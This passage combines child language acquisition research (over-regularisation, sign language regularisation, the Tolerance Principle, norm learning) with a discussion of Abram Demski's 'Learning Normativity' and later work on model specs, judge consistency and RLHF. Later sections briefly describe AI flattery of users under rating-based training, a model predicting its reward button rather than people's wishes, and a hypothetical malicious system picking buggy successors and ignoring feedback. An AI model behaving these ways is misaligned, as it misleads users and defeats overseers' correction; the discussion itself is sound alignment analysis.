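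Individual children over-regularised at very different rates. In the earlier version of the study, Marcus and colleagues reported separate figures for 25 of them. Six never over-regularised in the recordings, and most others did so less than 8 per cent of the time, but a boy called Abe reached 23 per cent. Abe's error rate also varied widely between verbs. He used *said* correctly 277 times and made three mistakes with it, but he said *wrote* once and "writed" seven times.

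The reply *More overregularizations after all* (2000) argues that low overall error rates can hide periods in which children treat the regular form as an alternative. For example, Abe's combined error rate for *say* and *write* is 10 out of 288, about 3.5 per cent, although he nearly always got *write* wrong. The reply finds substantial periods of over-regularisation in Abe, Adam and Sarah. Both sides can accept the 2.5 per cent figure, but it doesn't show that a child who says "writed" knows that *wrote* is the right word.

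The 1992 study proposes that children have a rule for adding *-ed* and a memory for irregular forms. Remembering *came* blocks the rule, but a child who doesn't remember it in time applies the rule and says "comed". This fits the finding that children make fewer mistakes with forms they hear often. But such errors don't necessarily require an explicit rule. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a simple neural network that produced them without one. They suggested that the errors begin because children suddenly learn many regular verbs, but the 1992 study found no support for this. That counts against their model, though not against every possible network.

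### Making an inconsistent language consistent

Most children hear adults use irregular verbs correctly nearly all the time. A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon had much less reliable teachers. His deaf parents were the only people he saw use American Sign Language. They had not learned it until their late teens, and they made the mistakes typical of late learners, sometimes using a required form and sometimes omitting or replacing it.

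Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport tested Simon at age seven for *When learners surpass their models*. When the family described moving objects, his parents produced the required movements roughly 70 per cent of the time and Simon nearly 90 per cent, about as well as children whose parents were native signers. He did less well with the complicated system of handshapes that stand for types of object, but was still more consistent than his parents.

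One of Simon's mistakes makes it unlikely that he was learning from native signers without the researchers' knowledge. His parents usually represented vehicles with a handshape that is not normal in American Sign Language, and Simon used it consistently. If he had been learning from native signers, he should have picked up their handshape instead. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) explains that he took the most frequent forms in his parents' signing and used them almost all the time. This usually made his signing more correct, because his parents were right more often than not, but it made his signs for vehicles consistently wrong by the norms of other signers.

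A single child could be exceptional, but Newport and Danielle Ross later found the same tendency in three deaf children of hearing parents. To compare children with adults, Carla Hudson Kam and Newport invented small languages that were inconsistent in controlled ways. Their first comparison, *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (2005), found that adults reproduced the inconsistency they had heard, while many children aged five to seven replaced it with a pattern of their own.

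The 2009 experiment tested this with several kinds of inconsistency. Sixteen adults and 30 children, whose average age was nearly six, learned a language called Sillyspeak, which had 12 nouns, four verbs and a word like *the* that followed the noun. Over six short sessions, an experimenter acted out sentences with toys but never explained the grammar. One group heard this word after every noun. The other groups heard it after 60 per cent of nouns. After the rest, one group heard nothing, another heard one of two alternative words, and another heard one of four. Everyone then described new scenes.

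On average, children and adults used the main word about equally often, but an average doesn't show how consistent each speaker was. If three children always use a word and two never do, the group average is 60 per cent, although no child uses it 60 per cent of the time. According to Hudson Kam and Newport, children almost always made the inconsistent forms regular, while adults did so only with the most complex inconsistencies. In a separate experiment, adults largely settled on the main word when it competed with many rare alternatives.

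The tendency may not be specific to language. When one of two lights flashes 70 per cent of the time at random, adults who have to guess the next flash usually pick that light about 70 per cent of the time. This makes them right on only 58 per cent of guesses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas always picking the more common light would make them right on 70 per cent. Young children are more likely than adults to pick the common light every time. This may be because they can't keep track of complicated probabilities as well as adults can, so they settle on a simpler pattern.

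Nicaraguan Sign Language is a larger natural example. Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another, and most used gestures they had developed at home. New schools in Managua then brought deaf children together, and they began to build a shared language. Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola studied one of its grammatical devices, in which a signer makes several signs towards the same place to show that they concern the same person. For example, making the signs for "see" and "pay" towards the same place shows that the man who was seen is also the man who was paid. Older signers used the device inconsistently. Children who joined the community in later years, and at a young age, used it more often and with a more definite meaning.

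Hudson Kam and Newport note that nobody has detailed records of what each of these children saw, so it is harder than in Simon's case to say exactly what they changed. But the younger children seem to have helped create the norms that they and later children would follow. They could not have been recovering an established standard from imperfect evidence, because the older signers didn't have one to pass on.

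### How children learn what not to say

Making forms more regular doesn't explain how children learn the limits of a pattern. English speakers can say either "John told the story to Bill" or "John told Bill the story". They can say "John donated the painting to the museum", but not "John donated the museum the painting". Yang (2015) asks how a child could learn this. Nobody tells her that the last sentence is wrong, and she can't conclude that it is wrong merely because she hasn't heard it. If she did, she would have to reject nearly every new sentence, including those that are correct but rare.

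Charles Yang's own answer is the Tolerance Principle, the limit on exceptions that may also explain why Russian has no accepted form for "I will win". A rule for N words survives e exceptions only if:

e ≤ N / ln N

The formula comes from comparing how long a speaker takes to find a word's form with and without a rule. Suppose a speaker with a rule has to check all e exceptions before applying it to a regular word. Without a rule, she has to search a list of all N words, starting with the most common. If the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, an average search takes about N / ln N steps. For a large vocabulary, the rule therefore saves time as long as e is below roughly that number.

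| Words the rule could cover | Exceptions it can survive | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14% |

English has about 180 irregular verbs. A learner who knew them all would need a total of around 1,300 verbs to keep the *-ed* rule. Young children know far fewer verbs, and many of the most common ones are irregular. A child who knows 50 verbs can tolerate 12 exceptions, so if 20 of her verbs are irregular, she shouldn't have the rule yet. This would explain why children use *came* correctly for a while before they begin to say "comed".

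To decide whether *donate* fits the pattern of "told Bill the story", the child counts the verbs of giving and telling that she knows. If she knows 20, the rule can have at most six exceptions, so she will extend the pattern to all of them only if she has heard at least 14 used that way. Otherwise she uses the pattern only with the verbs she has heard in it. A young child who knows mostly verbs like *give* and *tell* may extend the pattern too far, then drop the rule after learning enough verbs like *donate*.

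In 2016, Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the principle with an invented language of nine nouns, for which the limit is four exceptions. Children who learned five regular plurals and four irregular ones applied the regular ending to nearly all new nouns, but children who learned three regular plurals and six irregular ones did not. Adults roughly reproduced the frequencies they had heard in both cases. The children's results are impressive support for such a precise prediction. The principle is harder to test on natural languages, because the result depends on which words the child counts together, and a researcher who can choose that group after seeing the data can often make the numbers fit the prediction.

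Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg proposed in 2011 that learners notice when speakers avoid a form by consistently using an alternative. English speakers say "the boy who's asleep" rather than the shorter "the asleep boy". A learner who expects "the asleep boy" but keeps hearing the longer version instead has some reason to think the shorter one is wrong. Boyd and Goldberg taught adults invented adjectives such as *ablim*. After hearing sentences like "The cow that's ablim moved", people were more likely to avoid "the ablim cow". They didn't draw the same conclusion from "The cow that's ablim and proud of itself moved", presumably because *proud of itself* can't go before a noun, which explained the word order.

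That last result is good evidence that people consider *why* a speaker avoided a form. But a child can reason this way only if she hears the alternative often enough. Yang replied that clauses such as "who's asleep" are too rare in speech to children. He thinks children notice that *asleep* otherwise behaves like *here* and *over*, which don't go before nouns, and conclude that *asleep* doesn't either. Each account could be right about different words, since children hear some alternatives very often, such as *mice* instead of "mouses".

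Michael Ramscar, Melody Dye and Stewart McCauley explained the disappearance of "mouses" in 2013 by what children expect to hear. A child learns from *dogs* and *cats* that words for several things end in *s*, so when she sees several mice she partly expects "mouses". Hearing *mice* makes that expectation weaker. A simple version of the learning rule is:

change in V = r × (λ − V)

Here V is the strength of the expectation, λ is 1 if the expected form occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and r sets the speed of learning. If V is 0.6 and r is 0.1, hearing *mice* lowers the expectation of "mouses" by 0.06, to 0.54. After the child has heard *mice* ten times, it is about 0.21. Hearing *mice* therefore has much the same effect as a correction, even though nobody has corrected the child.

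More strangely, their full model predicted that practice with regular plurals would increase errors like "mouses" in younger children but reduce them in older ones. After a memory test on things with regular plurals, four-year-olds made more of these errors and six-year-olds made fewer. An account based only on how well children remember *mice* wouldn't obviously predict this, since the test gave them no practice with that word.

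### Using frequencies without copying them

In all three explanations, children learn what is correct statistically, from repeated experience of what people say, but they don't simply treat the more frequent form as correct. In Boyd and Goldberg's account, they learn from how often an alternative occurs where they expected something else. In Ramscar's, they adjust their expectations after each unexpected word. Yang's learner counts different words rather than occurrences, so a thousand uses of *went* count as only one exception. Once a rule passes the test, the learner applies it to every new verb.

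If any of these accounts is right, the claim that correctness can't be inferred from how often people say things should be read fairly narrowly, as meaning that frequency is not itself the standard. People can still learn the standard largely from usage, as children do and as language models partly do with far more text. They also need a way of generalising. The adults and children who learned Sillyspeak heard the same frequencies, but most adults reproduced them while most children made the language regular, so the frequencies alone didn't determine what either group would learn.

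A shared way of generalising could also explain why no child learns quagreement, the rule that reverses verb agreement in sentences longer than any on record. It would not explain why following that rule would be a mistake. Simon generalised as other children do, but his handshape for vehicles was still wrong by the standards of the wider signing community. If he had grown up in a village where everyone had learned from his parents, the same handshape would probably have been correct.

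### "This is wrong!"

A child who has stopped saying "mouses" may have learned only that people say "mice", not that "mouses" is a mistake. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, distinguish statistical expectations from normative ones. Someone who expects his neighbour to visit the bakery on Saturday may be surprised if she stays at home, but won't think she has done anything wrong. Researchers can measure babies' surprise by how long they look at something, but this doesn't show which kind of expectation the babies had. Researchers can learn more by seeing whether a child objects.

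In experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and others, an adult showed young children a new game with an invented name, such as "daxing". A hand puppet then joined in and did something different. Children of about two or three often protested, saying things like "This is wrong!", although the puppet's action did them no harm. By the age of three they objected only if the puppet was supposed to be playing the game, and not if it had announced that it would do something else. Adults similarly don't treat bad grammar as an actor's mistake when it is in the script.

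Children may need to see an action only once to infer a norm. In a study by Marco Schmidt and others, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take some junk out of a rubbish bag and push a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The action had no obvious purpose, and the stranger wasn't teaching them anything. When someone else later used the objects differently, the children protested. They didn't protest if the stranger had made the original action look accidental. Seeing an action once can't show children how often people do it, so they must have relied on something other than frequency, such as whether the stranger acted on purpose.

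They were also wrong, since there is no correct way to push a snail shell. Schmidt and Rakoczy call this tendency "promiscuous normativity" and suggest that it may help children quickly learn the many conventions of their culture. As in over-regularisation, children go further than the evidence supports. If children learned grammar this way, they might treat every slip they heard as a norm. Speakers who correct themselves may prevent some of this by showing that the first version was an accident, but the game experiments don't test that.

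There is less direct evidence that young children enforce norms of grammar. Roy Pea found in 1982 that two- and three-year-olds, like the parents in Brown and Hanlon's study, corrected factual errors: they objected when adults said false things about what was in front of them. Later experiments found that three-year-olds blame the speaker for a false description but the listener for ignoring an instruction. These norms for using language concern truth and obedience, not sentence structure.

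Researchers also disagree about where the ability to learn norms comes from. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, describe views ranging from an innate psychology of norms to ordinary learning by association and reward. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that any single mechanism is responsible and think the mechanism may vary between norms, and even between people. If so, a child might learn how to play a game mainly by watching what people do on purpose, but learn verb agreement mainly by finding patterns in what people say.

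## What the case of grammar suggests for teaching machines human norms

Children learn grammar from imperfect evidence. In his 2020 essay *Learning Normativity*, which uses grammar as its main example, Abram Demski argued that AI systems would have to learn human norms in general the same way. Demski was then working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

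Demski observes that what people say, what they judge to be correct and the rules they can state are all good evidence of correct usage, though correct usage may differ from each of them. Nearly everyone still learns correct usage. He concludes that a machine could also learn a standard for which nobody can provide a perfect training signal, as long as it treats no single signal as final. Machine learning researchers usually treat one signal as final, which they call a gold standard, and measure the accuracy of everything else against it.

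In his view, imitation alone would not be enough, because a system that only imitates human text also learns to reproduce its typos. A person can learn from her teachers and still end up writing better than they do.

### What such a learner would need

Demski lists nine requirements, but most of them develop four ideas. One is that any piece of feedback may be wrong. Suppose a teacher marks "It's me" as a mistake. A machine that treated her mark as certain would give the sentence no chance of being correct, and no later evidence could change that. Demski suggests letting people indicate only the strength of a piece of evidence. If the machine starts with a probability of 50 per cent that the sentence is correct and counts the mark as 9 to 1 against it, the probability falls to 10 per cent. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 3 to 1 in favour, would then bring the odds to 27 to 9 and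 the probability to 75 per cent.

The machine should also be able to reinterpret feedback later. People who call something weird often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes mean that it is bad. The machine might learn that somebody's ratings are less reliable just before lunch. If it learned that the teacher was enforcing a prescriptive rule, it could reinterpret some of her past marks as evidence of what schools teach. It shouldn't discard them all, because she was probably right to mark "the dogs is" as wrong.

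Another requirement is learning at every level. A learner of English has to find out which sentences are correct, whose corrections to trust, and how to tell whose corrections to trust. Similarly, if alignment researchers can't write down what people value, they can have a machine learn it, but then they have to specify how it should learn, and they may get that wrong too. Demski wants the machine to keep learning at all these levels. People can't comment on infinitely many levels, so the machine has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

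Finally, people should be able to give feedback on how the system reasons. A student who always matches the verb to the nearest noun will correctly write "The keys to the cabinets are missing", so a teacher who sees only that sentence cannot detect the faulty rule. Similarly, a machine that people train with a reward button may predict its rewards best by modelling the button instead of what they want. Its predictions would be accurate, but someone who could inspect its reasoning could object to the method. Demski adds that people should be able to give such feedback on every part of the system, including the part that processes feedback.

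The machine should generalise from these objections, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a learner gives four hypotheses a probability of 25 per cent each, and two of them share a fault. If somebody rules out one of those two, the usual calculation raises each of the other three to about 33 per cent, including the one with the same fault. Demski wants an objection to one faulty hypothesis to also count against the other.

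### Recursive quantilizers

To show that the requirements aren't hopeless, Demski sketched a design that uses quantilizers. A quantilizer has a way of scoring actions and a "safe distribution", a source of actions that are rarely disastrous, such as a model of what people normally do. It picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the safe distribution, rather than looking for the action with the highest score. This guards against errors in the scoring. If a share c of the actions in the safe distribution is catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most c/q. For example, if one action in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

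In the recursive version, a quantilizer selects whole systems. Each system can give answers and also supply the scoring method or the safe distribution for selecting further systems. The process repeats until another round makes no difference. People could then give feedback on the answers, the scoring of answers, the scoring of scoring methods, and so on.

Demski assessed the design against his own list and thought it failed most on reinterpretation. It turned each piece of feedback into a fixed adjustment, so nothing it learned later about what people meant could change how it responded to that feedback. He also doubted that feedback could reach the whole process. A malicious system at the start might select harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, leaving people nothing to object to.

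He tried to fix both problems later the same year in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. In this version, the first round takes human feedback literally, and later rounds can interpret it more freely. People who saw the system go wrong could always add feedback that changed the first round and therefore every later round. But in practice they would have to add most of their feedback during training, and by then the system might be so sure they were mistaken that it ignored them.

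By the end of that essay, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. If every round multiplied the risk by 100, as in the example above, a risk of one in a million could reach one in 100 after two rounds, and after three there would be no guarantee. Later rounds might get better at detecting catastrophes, but he couldn't show that they would improve enough. The design is therefore best read as an illustration of the requirements. He continued the work in other essays, which he collected under the title *Pointing at Normativity*.

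### Many norms in one language

In 2021 Jérémy, writing for himself, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, reviewed *Learning Normativity* in the style of academic peer review. He objected that a language has no single correct usage for a machine to learn, because journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and what readers will believe in a story depends on the genre. He also claimed that rules for correct usage don't exist, and that attempts to establish them are linguistic prescription, usually with a social or political aim.

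The second claim goes too far, because a grammarian can describe a norm without prescribing it. Having many varieties of a language isn't a serious problem for Demski either, since a machine could learn the norms of each, as many people learn two or three.

But the objection does succeed against part of Demski's essay. He says that people could recognise superhuman use of language, such as perfect spelling and grammar, more exciting writing, better arguments and wider knowledge. The reviewers accept that superhuman grammar may make sense, but deny that exciting writing is an extension of it. They are probably right, because a writer could follow every norm of English syntax and still be dull, and readers who agree about her grammar may disagree about whether she is dull. The reviewers suggest that a machine could outperform people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, without getting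 closer to a single ideal.

The review also notes that systems that examine their own reasoning may not all reach the same conclusions about norms. This is another form of the quagreement problem, since two learners can generalise the same feedback differently. Demski's requirements don't remove the problem, but they keep more of the machine open to correction when people notice that it has generalised badly.

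### How much feedback people can give

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. He thought that people who reason abstractly about how a machine should learn often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. Linguistics provides some support for his view. Nearly all English speakers can tell that "Fetch quickly it" is wrong, but experts still disagree about how much weight such judgements deserve.

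Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but said that the system should be *able* to use feedback at any level without needing to receive it at every level, because it could extend what it learned at lower ones. Shah asked what would happen if people couldn't give feedback above the fifth level. Demski replied that if the cause was limited memory, the system should try to work out what they would have said with a better memory. Linguists reason in much the same way when they call a sentence with several embedded clauses grammatical although speakers can't keep track of it. Both approaches raise the worry that nobody can easily check the extension.

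Shah also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, since a reasonably good way of interpreting feedback might be enough. He gave the example of a common assumption called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The larger β is, the fewer mistakes people make. Demski objected that this assumption implies that the most common action is the best one, which is wrong wherever most people make the same mistake. A learner of English who relied on it would learn the correct verb in "The key to the cabinets is missing", because most speakers use it, but would also learn any error that was more common than the correct form.

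Shah agreed, and said that researchers should replace the assumption as systems became more capable. He thought they could use a method that was good enough for now, even if it wouldn't work for unlimited capability, then notice when it began to fail and fix it, as long as the system didn't prevent them. He added that a simple training method can produce a system that interprets people more subtly than the method does. Demski expected any fixed way of interpreting feedback to break down eventually, and thought that even a system slightly more capable than any human could do great harm if its values were somewhat wrong. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether people would notice a failure in time, which the case of grammar can't settle.

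### If English stopped changing

One commenter on the original essay wondered whether the rules were hard to state mainly because language changes. He suggested that the Académie française could probably produce a fairly good set of rules for French if the language never changed. Demski replied that the problem would remain even if English were frozen today. People still couldn't get the rules directly from the statistics, and they could state more and more of the rules without stating them all. He also thought a community that kept correcting its norms would change its language in the process, and would probably want the language to be adaptable.

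Demski seems to be right about most of this. In a frozen language, speakers would still make common slips, and the record would still lack correct sentences that nobody had said. The commenter has a better case about stated rules, because a complete grammar of a frozen language, like the one Culicover imagined, would never go out of date, though its readers would still have to apply it correctly.

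### Imitation, principles and ratings

Developers of language models already use all three of Demski's sources. They first train a model to imitate a huge amount of text, which gives it a good grasp of grammar along with much else. They then adjust its behaviour with written principles, human ratings or both.

Some American judges have tried using language models, which learn from large amounts of text, to find out what a word ordinarily means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and reports that a model gave an unqualified yes with a tidy explanation, but the opposite answer to other prompts. People may have no settled usage here, just as English speakers have no settled verb for "Either I or my brother ___ responsible". If so, a confident answer hides this. The model's training probably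 included more than imitation, so the example doesn't show that imitation caused the overconfidence. Still, training on more text wouldn't produce a convention that people don't have.

Schlangen, in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), objects more generally to learning from text alone. He argues that language rests on public standards with authority over its speakers, and that adding images or video to the training material doesn't address this.

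A problem with written principles is that somebody has to apply them. OpenAI publishes a model specification, which describes how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They had three AI models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the specification.

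The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. One judge found nothing false in it, while another thought leaving out well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. Other requests exposed conflicts within the document. When a question could serve either research or harm, answering might break a safety principle, and refusing might break the instruction to assume good intentions.

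A rule's effect can also depend on the rules around it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges check 500 conversations against 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's specification. The judges applied each rule both alone and as part of the full list. Their verdicts differed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge, and were almost always more lenient with the full list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

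The share of conversations with inconsistent verdicts rose from roughly 10 to 30 per cent with two rules to 40 to 80 per cent with the full list. Some increase would be expected from having more verdicts. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of its separate verdicts, and these errors were independent, it would make at least one in about 44 per cent of conversations with 57 rules. The change in verdicts on individual rules is better evidence that the surrounding rules affect how a judge interprets each one. Courts also interpret parts of a law in the light of the whole, so this isn't always a fault, but here nobody had decided that the rules should weaken one another. Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by training a judge or rewriting the rules. More explicit rules can therefore help, although the regress argument implies that they can't be enough on their own.

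Even when people agree on what each principle requires, a list may leave open how to combine them. Suppose two principles favour one answer and a third, more reliable principle favours another. A majority vote selects the first answer, but a rule that prioritises the most reliable principle selects the second. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes comparing such methods and using their disagreement to measure how much the written principles leave open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what the instruction to be "just" tells a model, and recommends adding human decisions about particular cases from many cultures. That would combine two of Demski's sources, and the decisions would help show what the principles mean.

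Ratings have a different weakness, which is that they can reward flattery. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes answers with high predicted scores more likely. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises evidence from Sharma and others that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, and that training on their preferences sometimes makes models agree at the expense of truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers.

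*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training method or both strengthen this agreement. It proposes a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. This treats ratings as informative but biased in a known direction, which is part of what Demski wanted. But researchers had to identify the bias and write the correction themselves. A machine that met Demski's requirements would learn to make such corrections, including for biases nobody had listed in advance.

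### Where grammar is the easier case

The analogy with grammar works best as an argument against relying on any one source. AI judges that disagree about a specification face much the same problem as the learner who had to work out which noun was the main one in "the box of matches". Flattering answers can win raters' approval, much as "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to readers who don't stop to ask what it compares. Grammar also shows that a learner can learn from such sources, at least if it generalises as people do.

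However, speakers within a community largely agree on grammar, and people agree less on morality. English speakers agreed almost completely about which adjectives go with *fall* and *grow* without ever having discussed it, while people who have discussed abortion or capital punishment for years still disagree. Adding human decisions from many cultures may show a machine what "just" means in easy cases, but in contested cases the decisions will conflict, and somebody has to choose which to follow or how to compromise.

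It would help machines to know which cases are contested. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a policy as ambiguous to the extent that people would disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. A machine could use such a measure to recognise when it should ask or hold back, but not to determine who was right.

Morality also differs from grammar in that a whole community can be wrong about it. A child who grows up where everyone says "two adders" learns to speak correctly, but growing up where everyone approves of slavery doesn't teach a child what is right. Olson argued in 2022 that machines which learn ethics purely from human examples need to be lucky in their examples, and that they should have some basic moral constraints from the start. It is unclear who would write the constraints, and a constraint that nothing can revise would conflict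 with Demski's requirements. But Demski's description of norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people fits grammar and etiquette better than it fits morality, because people can negotiate an unjust arrangement.

The other important difference is that a child learning grammar isn't searching for her parents' mistakes, so an occasional mistake does little harm. If the children in Brown and Hanlon's study had spoken only to win their parents' approval, they should have become truthful and ungrammatical, yet they learned the grammar.

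Training on ratings in effect selects for the raters' errors. Suppose ten of 10,000 possible answers deserve the highest rating, and a rater gives it to those ten and, by mistake, to ten bad ones. The rater is wrong about only one answer in 1,000. But if a model learns to produce only the top-rated answers, and produces all 20 equally often, half of its answers will be bad. If the bad ones are easier to produce, the result will be worse. Demski thinks that imitating people might get a machine 99 per cent of the way to their norms, and leaves open whether that is enough for safety. For grammar it would usually be enough, since a reader can overlook an extra *from*. It is much less reassuring when a powerful system searches for the actions that score best, because those may come disproportionately from the remaining 1 per cent.
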